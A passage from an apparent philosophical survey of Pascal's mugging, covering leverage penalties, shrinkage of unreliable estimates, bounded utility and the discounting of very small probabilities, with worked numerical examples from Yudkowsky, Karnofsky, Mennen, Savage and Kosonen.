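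The argument as stated covers only payoffs to other people, whereas Bostrom's mugger promised happy days to Pascal himself. The same reasoning applies to his case if we count moments in a life instead of people. In a life of 10¹⁸ days, few days can decide all the rest, so someone needs a good deal of evidence to believe that today is one of them. Yudkowsky allows for this by restating the argument in terms of points in a network of causes, which needn't be people.

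The counting argument fails if the population is infinite. In an infinite line of people, for example, everyone could control the fates of the next million. Branwen objects that a theory of rationality shouldn't depend on what cosmologists currently think about the size of the universe. Yudkowsky answers that if problems arise only when infinity is involved, perhaps infinity is the problem. His answer gives a reason to hope for a better treatment of infinite worlds but doesn't provide one.

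### What early humans can believe

A penalty of this kind lowers the prior probability that anyone matters much, but enough evidence can overcome it. Branwen objects that it would put the chance of humanity being able to do anything about global warming at one in hundreds of billions or trillions, since that many people may live in the centuries to come. That is only the chance before considering the evidence. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so about 40 bits would raise odds of one in a trillion to even, and climate science can supply much more than that.

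Yudkowsky works through a more extreme case. The galaxies that humans could one day reach contain around 10⁸⁰ atoms, which he takes as a very rough stand-in for 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life. About 10¹¹ humans have lived so far, for at most a century or so each, and what they do may determine whether any of that future happens. If up to ten decisions of similar importance can share responsibility for someone's fate, the prior probability of being in such a position is about

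10 × 10¹¹ / 10⁸⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁸.

Overcoming a leverage penalty of 10⁶⁸ takes about 226 bits of evidence, because 2²²⁶ is roughly 10⁶⁸. The eyes send the brain roughly a million bits a second. Not all of those bits are relevant, but a person looking around a room on Earth sees things that almost nobody in a future spread across galaxies would see. Taken at face value, those sights are enough to establish that the person is an early human. They would be weaker evidence if future people ran many simulations of their ancestors, but the leverage penalty itself is no reason to think they will.

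Believing that one is especially influential among early humans takes little more evidence. If 10,000 people make a major contribution to a project that secures the future, being one of them is a further one-in-10-million coincidence, which takes about 23 bits of evidence to overcome. Nearly all of the improbability comes from being an early human, so the penalty doesn't justify ignoring large but ordinary stakes.

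Yudkowsky also thinks that the sums in Bostrom's story are too small to cause trouble. He would give a random stranger less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of having such powers, and the stranger's story might well take more than 332 bits to describe, which gives a prior below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A prior that low would offset a promise to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives, but not a googolplex (a 1 followed by a googol zeros), because nobody could claim that the story takes a googol bits to describe.

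### Pascal's Muggle

For numbers like a googolplex, the leverage penalty creates a problem that Yudkowsky calls Pascal's Muggle, after the Harry Potter word for a person without magic. A stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars, and the victim replies that the chance of being able to do so much good is about one in a googolplex. The stranger's clothes then turn into black robes filled with galaxies, a gap opens in the sky, and people in the next street start screaming. The victim still refuses, because this isn't enough evidence to overcome such a low starting probability.

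The victim is right, given the prior. Making the odds even would take about a googol bits of evidence, which is more than any brain can take in. Yudkowsky estimates that a century of experience could supply a likelihood ratio of at most 10 to the power 10²⁶, whereas a googolplex is 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰. Long before the evidence became that strong, it would be more likely that the victim's neurons had rearranged themselves by chance to produce the whole scene.

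The victim is a physicist, and a few days later a colleague presents simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The equations also imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people. Everyone alive today would then have a chance to affect a googolplex of lives, so the physicist has to reject the equations, no matter how strong the telescope evidence is. This is much worse than refusing a stranger, because a rule for handling muggers now restricts which laws of physics a person can believe.

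Yudkowsky found a partial way out. Let N be the number of lives on offer, and suppose that the victim starts with a probability of 1/N and then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of L. As long as the probability remains tiny, it rises to about L/N, and

expected lives saved = N × L/N = L.

He puts the likelihood ratio of the torn sky at a billion or more. Handing over the five dollars then saves at least a billion lives in expectation, whether the stranger has promised to save 3↑↑↑3 lives or 3↑↑↑4. Before the sky opens, a bare promise is worth about one life at most. The amount the victim is willing to pay is therefore proportional to the strength of the evidence, and the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

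Handing over the money is sensible, but it is strange that the victim does so while believing that the chance of its doing any good is only about a billion in 3↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky finds this reasoning suspiciously clever. He says that if the sky opened, he would conclude that his prior had been wrong, pay the five dollars and listen carefully to what the stranger said about probability.

### Evidence that one only imagines

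The mugger can exploit that reaction, by asking the victim to imagine the torn sky without producing it. Anyone who would take the claim seriously after seeing the sky open must already give it some probability, because

probability of the claim now ≥ probability of seeing the sky open × probability of the claim given that sight.

Suppose the victim thinks there is a 10⁻¹² chance of ever seeing the sky open, and would give the stranger one chance in 1,000 of telling the truth if it did. The victim should then already give the claim a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵. Multiplied by 3↑↑↑3 lives, that is more than enough to justify paying, even if the sky hasn't opened.

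Yudkowsky refuses anyway, and admits that this makes his probabilities incoherent. He defends this by pointing to limited computing power. A person might give a theorem even odds, then hear of a lemma that seems clearly true and implies the theorem, and become 90 per cent sure of both. The two answers about the theorem conflict, but nobody can work out every consequence of their beliefs in advance. Yudkowsky thinks that seeing a real tear in the sky would reveal a similar mistake in his prior, but that the mugger has to produce the tear first.

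Alex Mennen, who published a critique of the leverage penalty in 2017, argues that the analogy supports the mugger. The person in the example becomes more confident in the theorem by thinking about the lemma, without making any new observation. Likewise, someone who thinks about the torn sky and realizes they would then believe the stranger has learned something about their present beliefs. Once they have done that thinking, limited computing power no longer excuses them from taking what they learned into account.

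This objection seems right. Yudkowsky also argues that he must give most hypotheses minute probabilities, or the total would exceed 1. But no one could consider anything like 10 to the power 10²⁶ separate hypotheses in a lifetime. Mennen points out that this limit on the total therefore can't force any hypothesis's probability down to one in 3↑↑↑3.

Mennen also considers how someone with such a low probability would make ordinary bets. Suppose the stranger, having torn the sky open, adds that if the promise is true, some unrelated and rather unlikely claim is true too. Most people would become somewhat more willing to bet on that claim at long odds, but someone who still gave the promise a probability of a billion in 3↑↑↑3 would have no reason to change their bets. So most people don't seem to hold the beliefs that the leverage penalty requires, even if they would pay the stranger whenever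 the penalty implies they should.

In *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the penalty "a crude hack". He too would refuse before the sky opens and pay afterwards, but because paying for mere words encourages liars, whereas someone who can tear open the sky has easier ways to get five dollars. One commenter replied that without the penalty, a tiny chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 people would outweigh any amount of trouble from liars. Mowshowitz answered that other people who reason as he does, including those in the worlds at stake, face the same choice, so his policy also has enormous consequences. This avoids infinitesimal probabilities, but only by weighing one set of vast payoffs against another.

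### Adding a complexity penalty

A leverage penalty doesn't justify refusing even an ordinary mugging. If the chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 people is exactly one in 3↑↑↑3, then five dollars saves one life on average, which is a bargain. Yudkowsky imagines a victim who haggles and offers a penny to save a five-hundredth as many people. The penalty makes this outcome 500 times more probable, so a penny also saves one life on average. The same thing happened with Branwen's penny deals.

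The sum over all possibilities is also still infinite, because a one-in-N chance of saving N people adds one expected life to the total, a one-in-(N + 1) chance of saving N + 1 people adds another, and so on.

Yudkowsky's solution is to apply the complexity penalty as well. If a program of K bits describes a world in which someone can affect N people, the probability of being that person is about 2⁻ᴷ × 1/N. The contribution to expected utility is then

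N × 2⁻ᴷ × 1/N = 2⁻ᴷ.

In the usual version of the complexity prior, these contributions add up to no more than 1, so the sum converges. It also stays finite after updating on evidence. For example, observing something that had a one-in-a-billion chance of happening multiplies the probability of any hypothesis by at most a billion, so the sum grows at most a billionfold.

Adding the second penalty also changes how the victim should respond to the torn sky. If the stranger's story takes 332 bits to describe, the promise alone has an expected value of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ lives, and evidence of only a billion to one raises this to 10⁻⁹¹. The victim should therefore keep refusing until they have about 300 more bits of evidence. This is demanding but possible, since seeing a hundred coin flips can convince someone of a sequence that had a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

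The combined prior is harder to interpret. Yudkowsky suggests a multiverse that contains every computable world, in which simpler worlds are more real and each world divides its share of reality among everything in it. He calls this share "magical reality fluid" to mark his confusion about it. He offers the proposal as his best idea for the prior of an artificial intelligence that has to add up such possibilities, and describes the problem as wide open.

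### Shrinking unreliable estimates

Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reached a similar conclusion without counting people. His *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) starts with restaurant reviews. A restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is probably better than one with three reviews averaging 5, because three reviews are weak evidence. BeerAdvocate allows for this by treating every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. This gives a beer with three perfect reviews a score of 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 a score of 4.70.

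Karnofsky treats claims about the value of an action in the same way. The prior is a bell curve, which represents how much good actions usually do, and the claim is an estimate with its own margin of error. The adjusted value is an average of the two in which each counts in inverse proportion to its variance, the square of its standard deviation. For a prior with mean m and standard deviation s, and an estimate X with standard deviation e,

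adjusted value = (m/s² + X/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²).

Now take a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mugger claims that paying is worth X, but the claim is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, so its standard deviation is also X. The formula becomes

adjusted value = (X/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X/(1 + X²).

For a claim of 1 this gives 0.5, for a claim of 10 about 0.1, and for a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. Above 1, a bigger claim makes paying less attractive. Karnofsky thinks this matches common sense, since a threat to harm one person is more believable than a threat to harm 100, and far more believable than a threat to harm 3↑↑↑3.

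The result depends heavily on the assumption that the error grows with the claim. If the standard deviation of the estimate were always 10, the adjusted value would be X/101, and the mugger could offset the adjustment by promising more. The bell curve also matters, because it gives an action less than one chance in 10³⁴⁹ of being more than 40 standard deviations better than average, and beyond that point the chance falls much faster than 1/X. If one unit is one life, early humans could hardly come to believe that they might affect 10⁸⁰ lives. Yudkowsky's bound on how much evidence a century can provide would rule out their reaching that belief, although the leverage penalty requires only 226 bits of evidence.

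A prior based on ordinary experience is a good guide to charities that resemble others one has seen. It is less clear that such experience supports an equally definite prior about a visitor from another dimension. GiveWell acknowledges that any particular prior is hard to justify, and Karnofsky is more confident in the intuitions behind the formula than in the formula itself.

Russell's (2022) *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* examines a related correction, for errors in Pascal's own probabilities. Pascal expects to meet two kinds of mugger equally often. One kind is honest with probability 10⁻¹⁶ and the other with probability 10⁻²⁰, but he can't tell them apart. The average is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so if he judges a mugger to be the more honest kind, he should halve the value he puts on the offer. An apparent expected value of 1.5 days falls to 0.75, which is less than the wallet is worth. But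 one of 100 days falls only to 50, so Pascal should still pay.

The correction also favors the muggers who look least trustworthy. If Pascal judges a mugger to be of the less honest kind, the mugger has to offer 1.5 × 10²⁰ days to make the deal look worth 1.5 days. At the average probability, that offer is worth about 7,500 days, so Pascal should plan to accept such offers. Russell also considers more realistic models, but the correction is always finite, so a large enough offer still outweighs it. Karnofsky avoids this only because his correction grows with the size of the claim.

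### Whether beliefs may depend on payoffs

The most serious objection to all these proposals is that they seem to derive beliefs from preferences. A probability should reflect what the world is like, and something doesn't become less likely to exist just because its existence would make a calculation awkward or give someone a reason to pay.

The objection succeeds against a formula that Pascal picks only because it lets him keep his money. It is weaker against Baumann, because people do break extravagant promises more often than modest ones. It also doesn't obviously apply to the counting argument, which would hold even for someone who didn't care about anyone. A bystander watching the mugging has no money at stake but should be just as doubtful as the victim, since very few people stand next to someone who controls 3↑↑↑3 lives.

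Defenders can add that the complexity prior doesn't come from evidence either. People favour simple hypotheses because they couldn't learn from experience otherwise, and they might favour hypotheses that give them little leverage because they couldn't make decisions otherwise. But the leverage assumption is riskier, because nothing a person might see could overcome a prior of one in 3↑↑↑3, whereas a few hundred bits of evidence can overcome a preference for simplicity.

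Mennen objects to the counting itself. Suppose there are N copies of a person, where N is 3↑↑↑3. A being with magic powers, who looks like an ordinary stranger, approaches one copy and will kill all the others unless that copy pays five dollars. Nothing similar happens to the other copies. One copy is certain to receive the offer, so there is no coincidence to penalise. Updateless choice recommends that the copies choose a single policy in advance. A policy of paying then saves almost N lives if the story is true, and the story's probability doesn't have to include a factor of 1/N.

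Mennen's follow-up, *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, reports a good reply. Consider another hypothesis on which there are also N copies but no magical beings, and ordinary liars approach one copy in every 10 billion. A policy of paying then costs N/10¹⁰ copies five dollars each. Suppose that a life is worth a million times as much as five dollars, and let q be the probability of the magical story and r the probability of the dull one. Paying is the better policy only if

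q × N × 10⁶ > r × N × 10⁻¹⁰,

which means that q/r has to be greater than 10⁻¹⁶. N has cancelled. The number of lives at stake makes no difference, as under the leverage penalty, and this time nobody has given anything a probability of 1/N to get that result.

But one can always think of a larger world. Mennen imagines one with N² copies, N magical beings who each control the fates of N of them, and no liars. Including this world makes paying better, by a margin far larger than the difference in the earlier comparison. Adding a world with N² copies and only liars then makes refusing better, adding one with N³ copies and more magical beings makes paying better again, and so on. Mennen compares this to asking whether 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … adds up to 0 or 1. The counting argument shows how rare positions of influence must be within a world, but gives no reason to expect the average number of people,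 over all the worlds that might be real, to be finite.

The answer also depends on how people should take their own existence into account. Suppose a fair coin decides whether one person or two people exist, and everyone who exists can bet on the number. Someone who cares equally about everyone's winnings should risk up to $2 to win $1 on there being two people, because two people collect if that bet wins. Larger worlds count for more in the same way when one policy covers everyone in them. Yudkowsky's prior divides each world's probability among its inhabitants, but a person who chooses for all of them and values them equally multiplies by their number, which cancels the division.

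Yudkowsky's picture of shares of reality could prevent this if a life in a crowded world mattered less because it had a smaller share. Each world's total value would then be limited, and the sums would converge. Mennen accepts that this would work, but doubts that such a quantity exists, and sees no reason to care less about some people if it doesn't. Discounting lives this way would also be a claim about their value, as well as about probability.

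Mennen thinks Yudkowsky's own unease also suggests that there is a limit to how much Yudkowsky values any outcome. Someone who really valued 3↑↑↑3 lives at 3↑↑↑3 times the value of one should be delighted to save a billion lives in expectation for five dollars, however small the probability. Yudkowsky was nervous about paying at those odds even after the sky had opened.

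## The view that utility has an upper limit

Mennen suspects that there is a limit to how much Yudkowsky values any outcome. The view that utility has an upper limit is a standard position in decision theory. On this view, Pascal may have assigned a reasonable probability to the mugger's promise, but he was wrong to concede that 10¹⁸ happy days would be 10¹⁸ times as good as one.

Utility is bounded if the utility of every outcome, however good or bad, lies between two fixed numbers. A better outcome can still always have a higher utility, but the increases have to shrink so that their total never passes the upper limit.

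### How a bound changes the calculation

If every utility lies between 0 and B, an expected utility can't exceed B, however many outcomes there are, because it is an average of numbers in that range. If the prizes in the St Petersburg game stop growing at 2⁴⁰ units (about a trillion), each of the first 40 flips adds one unit to the expected utility and all the later flips together add one more, so the game is worth 41 units.

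An agent with bounded utility can also safely stop counting hypotheses. If the ones it hasn't counted have a total probability of δ, they can change the difference between two acts by at most δ × B. De Blanc's agent with unbounded utility has no such guarantee. A bound also gives a definite answer in the small example where the better act kept switching between paying and refusing. If no payoff can exceed 1,000 units, refusing is better, at 23.9 to 22.9. But if the limit is 3,000, paying is better, at 37.4 to 34.3, so the agent still needs to know the limit.

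For a mugging, let B be the most that Pascal could possibly gain over his present situation, p the probability that paying would get it for him, and c the price, measured in the same units as B. He should pay only if

p × B > c.

Passing this test doesn't oblige him to pay, because the mugger may have promised much less than B. (For a threat, B is the most that he could lose.)

Whether the mugger succeeds depends on the size of the upper limit, B. Suppose x extra happy days have a utility of Bx/(B + x), which is almost x when x is small compared with B and approaches B as x grows. Pascal still gives the promise of 10¹⁸ days a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, and the wallet is still worth one day.

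| Upper limit B | Expected utility of the promise | Most that any promise could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 days | No limit |
| 10²⁰ days | 99 days | 10,000 days |
| 10¹² days | 0.0001 days | 0.0001 days |

With the lower limit, the promise is worth about nine seconds, so Pascal keeps his wallet. The mugger can't improve the offer by naming a bigger number. To change Pascal's mind, he would need enough evidence to make the promise 10,000 times more probable. With the higher limit, Pascal pays almost as readily as before.

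Even with the lower limit, Pascal can still be mugged. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), the philosopher Petra Kosonen points out that a tiny chance of reaching the limit is still worth something. Pascal has 10 livres in his wallet, so he should pay any amount below a thousandth of a livre. The mugger could also repeat the offer, though Pascal might treat the repeated offers as one, as he could with Branwen's penny deals.

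A very high limit gives hardly any protection. In one of Kosonen's dialogues, Satan offers to flip a coin for humanity every fifty years. Tails means fifty years of excruciating pain for everyone on Earth, and heads means a thousand googolplex happy planets. The chance that heads ever comes up is one in a googolplex. Pascal calculates that this chance is worth a thousand happy planets in expectation and accepts, which almost certainly condemns humanity to a billion years of torture. He would accept even if his utility were bounded, provided the limit were high enough.

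It is hard to find a limit that deals with both muggers and large ordinary stakes. Someone who wants 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life to count nearly in full needs a limit well above that value, and a mugger with a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of being honest can easily exploit a limit that high. Picking a lower limit just to keep one's wallet would be as ad hoc as Pascal's changes of formula. Utility is supposed to describe what a person values, and people can't revise their values whenever they would otherwise lose money. Perhaps a machine could. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an artificial general intelligence might change its own utility function to become immune to Pascal's mugging.

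### Savage's axioms

Some reasons to accept a bound are unrelated to muggers. The mathematician Karl Menger argued in 1934 that only bounded utility rules out infinite expected utility in every game like the St Petersburg one, because without a bound the prizes can always be made to grow fast enough to produce it. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) rejects this conclusion, arguing that a questionable step in Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 calculation misled Menger.

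A stronger argument comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 derived both probabilities and utilities from seven axioms about rational preference between acts, where an act fixes what will happen in every possible state of the world. *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that the first six axioms imply that a rational agent ranks acts with finitely many outcomes by their expected utility. The seventh, P7, extends the theory to acts with infinitely many outcomes. According to Wakker's *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (1993), Savage and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn later discovered that the axioms force utility to be bounded.

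P7 is a kind of dominance principle. If one act is at least as good as every outcome that a second act might produce, then the first act is at least as good as the second. The same holds with "at most" in place of "at least".

Fishburn's proof assumes, for contradiction, that utility has no upper limit. Some act then amounts to a St Petersburg game with prizes worth at least 2, 4, 8 units and so on. For simplicity, let the prizes have exactly these values. Call this act Original, and let Improved be the same game except that the prize for heads on the first flip is worth 3 units instead of 2.

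Both games are better than any single outcome. If an outcome is worth a million units, capping the prizes in either game at a high enough level leaves a gamble with finitely many outcomes and an expected utility above a million. By P7, the full game is at least as good as that gamble. Original is therefore better than every prize Improved could pay, so by P7 it is at least as good as Improved. But Improved pays more than Original half the time and the same amount otherwise, so the earlier axioms make Improved strictly better. This contradiction means utility must have an upper limit. The same argument with bad outcomes gives a lower limit.

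This argument depends on P7. Without it, utility can be unbounded, but nothing guarantees that an agent should rank acts with infinitely many outcomes by expected utility. Someone who wants unbounded utility can also question P7 directly. If a St Petersburg game is better than any prize it could pay, then it is unremarkable that Original is better than each of Improved's prizes, and it's unclear why this should make Original as good as Improved.

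Wakker instead attributes the bound on utility to Savage's requirement that an agent be able to rank every conceivable act. His version keeps the other axioms but requires a ranking only of acts with finite expected utility, and it allows utility to be unbounded. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) similarly attributes the bound to assuming that infinitely many events have positive probability and that every assignment of outcomes to them is an available act. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, also gives axioms that cover some gambles with infinitely many outcomes without forcing utility to be bounded.

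Ranking only gambles with finite expected utility may be the most natural way to keep unbounded utility, but it doesn't help an agent with a complexity prior, because that agent can't keep the excluded gambles out of its ordinary choices. It doesn't help Pascal either, because the mugger's offer has finite expected utility and is therefore still ranked.

Kosonen instead derives a bound from the continuity axiom in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's version of the theory. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the axiom requires some gamble between A and C to be worse than B. But if A's expected utility is infinite and C's is finite, every such gamble has infinite expected utility, like Hájek's coin toss, so none is worse than B.

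None of these arguments indicates how high the limit is. Savage's axioms allow a limit of 3↑↑↑3 as well as a limit of 100, so they don't by themselves imply that Pascal should keep his wallet.

### Close to the limit

An agent near its upper limit hardly cares about further gains, however large. If the limit on the value of happy lives is 10 billion, and value follows the same curve as Pascal's happy days, then 100 trillion lives have 99.99 per cent of the highest possible value. Saving 100 trillion people for certain would then be better than a 99.9 per cent chance of saving any larger number, which is the timidity that Beckstead and Thomas describe.

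Kosonen also repeats their example of a choice between two bets on a coin toss. The first creates an enormous number of happy lives on heads and gives one person a headache on tails. The second creates vastly more happy lives on heads and gives two people headaches on tails. If the lives in the first bet already bring utility close enough to its upper limit, the extra lives add almost nothing, and the second headache makes the second bet worse. Near the lower limit, a second lollipop on tails can make up for a vast number of additional miserable lives on heads.

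The agent's choices can also depend on how much value already exists elsewhere, as in the Egyptology objection. In another example, nobody knows whether humanity's past was great or mediocre. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that it contained 100 trillion happy lives and a 10 per cent chance that it contained only 10 billion. One option adds a trillion lives if the past was great, and the other adds a million if it was mediocre. With the limit at 10 billion, the trillion lives would add about 9,900 units of utility and the million would add about 250,000. The second option therefore has the higher expected utility, about 25,000 units compared with 8,900. The agent prefers a small chance of adding a million lives to a large chance of adding a trillion, because each new life adds less utility if the past was great.

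### Better for no one

Kosonen's main argument concerns people who accept bounded utility and also believe that the goodness of a world is the total well-being of everyone in it. Since there might be any number of people, that total has no upper limit, so they have to convert it into a bounded quantity, which Kosonen calls social utility. She shows that this conversion conflicts with ex ante Pareto, the principle that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, and better for someone, then it is better overall.

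The conflict is easiest to see if one person, Alice, cares only about her expected well-being. Some gambles then improve her prospects slightly but count as worse overall, because social utility rises more slowly as total well-being grows. One might reply that Alice could be cautious about risk in the same way, so suppose instead that she values her own well-being exactly as society would if she were the only person in the world.

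Suppose a total of W units of well-being has a social utility of 100W/(100 + W). Alice can choose a safe option that gives her 10 units, or a risky one that gives her 20 if a fair coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails. Counting only her well-being, the risky option has an expected utility of about 10.3 and the safe one about 9.1, so the risky option is better for her.

The case now also includes a large group of other people whom her choice doesn't affect. If the coin lands heads, they have very good lives worth a total of 900 units. If it lands tails, their lives are neutral and add nothing.

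| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total well-being, risky | 920 | 4 | 462 |
| Total well-being, safe | 910 | 10 | 460 |
| Social utility, risky | 90.2 | 3.8 | 47.0 |
| Social utility, safe | 90.1 | 9.1 | 49.6 |

When the coin lands heads, the world's utility is already near its upper limit, so Alice's extra 10 units add very little. Her loss on tails counts almost in full. On this view, the safe option is therefore better overall, although it is worse for Alice and makes no difference to anybody else.

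The problem arises for any curve with both an upper and a lower limit. Suppose a bet would raise or lower Alice's well-being by the same amount with equal probability. If taking the bet were at least as good overall however happy everyone else was, each equal step up in total well-being would add at least as much social utility as the step before, and social utility would have no upper limit. So declining must be better overall if everyone else is happy enough. By the same reasoning about the lower limit, taking the bet must be better overall if everyone else is miserable enough. But Alice's own prospects are the same in both cases, so the overall ranking disagrees with hers in at least one of them.

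The economist John Harsanyi published a theorem in 1955 showing that if individual and overall rankings both follow expected utility theory and satisfy ex ante Pareto, overall utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. If everyone counts equally and there is no limit on how many people might exist, that sum has no upper limit.

A defender of bounded utility could say it's worth insuring against a world with little good in it. That seems a poor thing to tell Alice, since nobody else gains from the insurance. Still, the argument isn't a reason to ignore small probabilities instead, because that view also violates ex ante Pareto, as Kosonen acknowledges.

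### One's own welfare and everyone else's

A limit on the value of one's own life is easier to accept than a limit on the value of everyone's. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises an argument by the economist Robert Aumann. If a person's utility had no upper limit, then for any probability, however small, some prize would be so good that the person should give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it and accept a much worse fate otherwise. Most people can't think of a prize like that. (The paper adds that this doesn't rule out giving a long and happy life an infinite utility, as long as nothing is better.)

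It is also plausible that someone who has already had a million happy years gains less from the next one. If they value later years less, any resulting loss is their own. But the millionth person saved has only one life, and it matters as much to them as the first person's life did to the first. Giving it less weight because so many others are already well off is much harder to defend. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* nevertheless accepts a bounded utility function for a utilitarian, based on several intuitions, including the common one that Pascal's wager must be wrong. It concedes that it has no fully satisfying argument.

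A limit on the value of one's own happiness is easier to accept than a limit on the value of other people's lives, but it stops only some muggers. If Pascal sets a modest limit on the value of his own happiness, he can turn down 1,000 quadrillion happy days. But if he sets no limit on the value of other people's lives, the mugger can offer to help orphans in the Seventh Dimension instead. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens strangers from the start, so a limit on the value of one's own happiness doesn't help against him.

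## The view that very small probabilities may be ignored

A cut-off on probability would help Pascal whoever the victims are, whereas a limit on the value of his own happiness would help only when that happiness is at stake. If he may treat a chance of one in 10 quadrillion as zero, the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

### Where to put the threshold

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who devised the St Petersburg game, suggested resolving it by ignoring cases with a very small probability, which he wrote "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even if they add a great deal to the expectation. Kosonen collects later suggestions about how small the probability must be. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. His contemporary Condorcet chose one in 144,768, the difference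 between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, because he thought nobody worried about that difference. Monton (2019), who calls the practice Nicolausian discounting, regards 50 tails in a row as negligible. That puts his threshold at about one in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks people may reasonably choose different ones.

Monton's threshold allows Pascal to refuse the mugger, but only narrowly. Pascal put the chance that the mugger would keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion, a fifth of the threshold. If he had put it at one in a quadrillion, he could not have ignored it, and a large enough promise would have persuaded him to hand over his wallet. Kosonen doubts that any threshold can exclude all the objectionable gambles and nothing else, because a gamble just above the threshold looks as bad as one just below it. A vague threshold might reduce this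 problem without removing it.

Monton argues that a rational person must ignore very small probabilities, while Nicholas Smith, in a 2014 paper, claims only that a rational person may. If Monton is right, Pascal makes a mistake by paying, but on Smith's view he may pay or refuse. Smith was mainly concerned with the Pasadena game, which has a definite value once the player ignores all the very long runs of flips. He lets the threshold for ignoring a probability vary from one situation to another, and in a choice with finitely many outcomes it may be lower than the probability of any of them. Someone could therefore accept Smith's view and still give the mugger's promise its full weight.

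### What the rule leaves out

Kosonen calls the simplest version naive discounting. For each option, the agent drops every outcome whose probability is below the threshold and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1. The agent then calculates expected utility in the usual way.

Under Buffon's threshold, we count only the outcomes in which the St Petersburg game ends within 13 flips, because it has a one in 8,192 chance of ending on the thirteenth flip and a one in 16,384 chance of ending on the fourteenth. Each counted outcome adds one unit to the expected value. Dividing the total by the remaining probability, 8,191/8,192, makes almost no difference, so the game is worth about 13 units under Buffon's threshold and about 50 under Monton's.

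The trouble is that the rule depends on what counts as one outcome. Suppose that a house has a 1 per cent chance of burning down this year. Divide the year into a billion moments, each about a thirtieth of a second long, and treat a fire that starts in each moment as a separate outcome. If the risk is spread evenly, each outcome has a probability of

0.01 / 1,000,000,000 = 10⁻¹¹,

which is far below Buffon's threshold and Condorcet's. The owner could ignore every one of the billion fires and cancel the insurance. Monton's threshold is lower, but 20 trillion or so moments would be enough to get below it.

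An obvious repair is to count outcomes as different only if one is better than another. If the owner doesn't care when the house burns down, all the fires are one outcome with a probability of 1 per cent. But a later fire is slightly better, since the owner has had more use of the house, so the fires count as different outcomes again. Kosonen gives the extreme case of a dart thrown at a board where every point pays a different amount. Each exact point has a probability of zero, so lowering the threshold doesn't help.

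### Attempts to repair it

Naive discounting also treats a free but tiny chance of a million dollars as no better than nothing. Using the neglected outcomes to break ties makes the free chance preferable, but a slightly more complicated case causes problems again.

Suppose that the threshold is 3 per cent, which is far too high but keeps the numbers simple, and that a machine draws a number from 1 to 100. The first lottery pays $10 on numbers 1 to 50, $100 on 51 and nothing otherwise. The second is the same except that it pays $100 on number 50. It is never worse and sometimes better. But in both lotteries the $100 prize falls below the threshold, so the values are

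first lottery: 0.50/0.99 × $10 = $5.05,

second lottery: 0.49/0.98 × $10 = $5.00.

The view ranks the worse lottery strictly higher, so a rule for breaking ties would not help. This happens because improving the prize on number 50 turned that number from an outcome that counts into one that is ignored.

Perhaps the rule should instead ignore improbable states of the world, such as the machine drawing number 50. One version compares two options at a time and groups together all the numbers across which neither option's payoff changes. Kosonen tests this version on three lotteries, with a threshold of 2 per cent.

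| Number drawn | Lottery A | Lottery B | Lottery C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $10 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $10 | $1 |
| 3 to 100 | $0 | $10 | $1 |

When A is compared with B, numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a probability of 2 per cent, which is large enough to count, so A wins by $20 to $10. When B is compared with C, number 1 is a separate state with a probability of 1 per cent, so it is ignored and B wins by $10 to $1. When C is compared with A, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states and both are ignored, so C wins by $1 to nothing. The rule therefore ranks A above B, B above C and C above A.

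Comparing all three at once avoids the cycle and ranks B first. But if C is removed, A ranks above B, even though nobody was going to choose C. A third version compares each lottery with doing nothing, and it makes the same mistake about number 50 as before.

Two of Kosonen's versions do better. Tail discounting orders an option's outcomes from worst to best and cuts a fixed amount of probability off each end. In the example with number 50, the two lotteries tie at about $5.11 after a 3 per cent cut at each end, and their full expected values then correctly favour the second. Stochastic discounting also gets this case right. It keeps the improbable prizes but counts them as no better than the best prize that the agent has a non-negligible chance of equalling or beating. Both versions also deal with the billion fires, which are all at the bad end and together make up 1 per cent however finely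 one divides them.

Tail discounting protects Pascal from Bostrom's mugger, whose reward is alone at the far end of the range of possible outcomes. It helps much less against Balfour's mugger, who says only that a small act could slightly raise humanity's chance of a vast future. Suppose that this chance is already 50 per cent and the act raises it by 10⁻¹⁶. The act makes a tiny difference, but neither a vast future nor extinction is improbable, so neither is in a tail and the increase counts in full. A vote that slightly raises a candidate's even chance of winning counts in full for the same reason.

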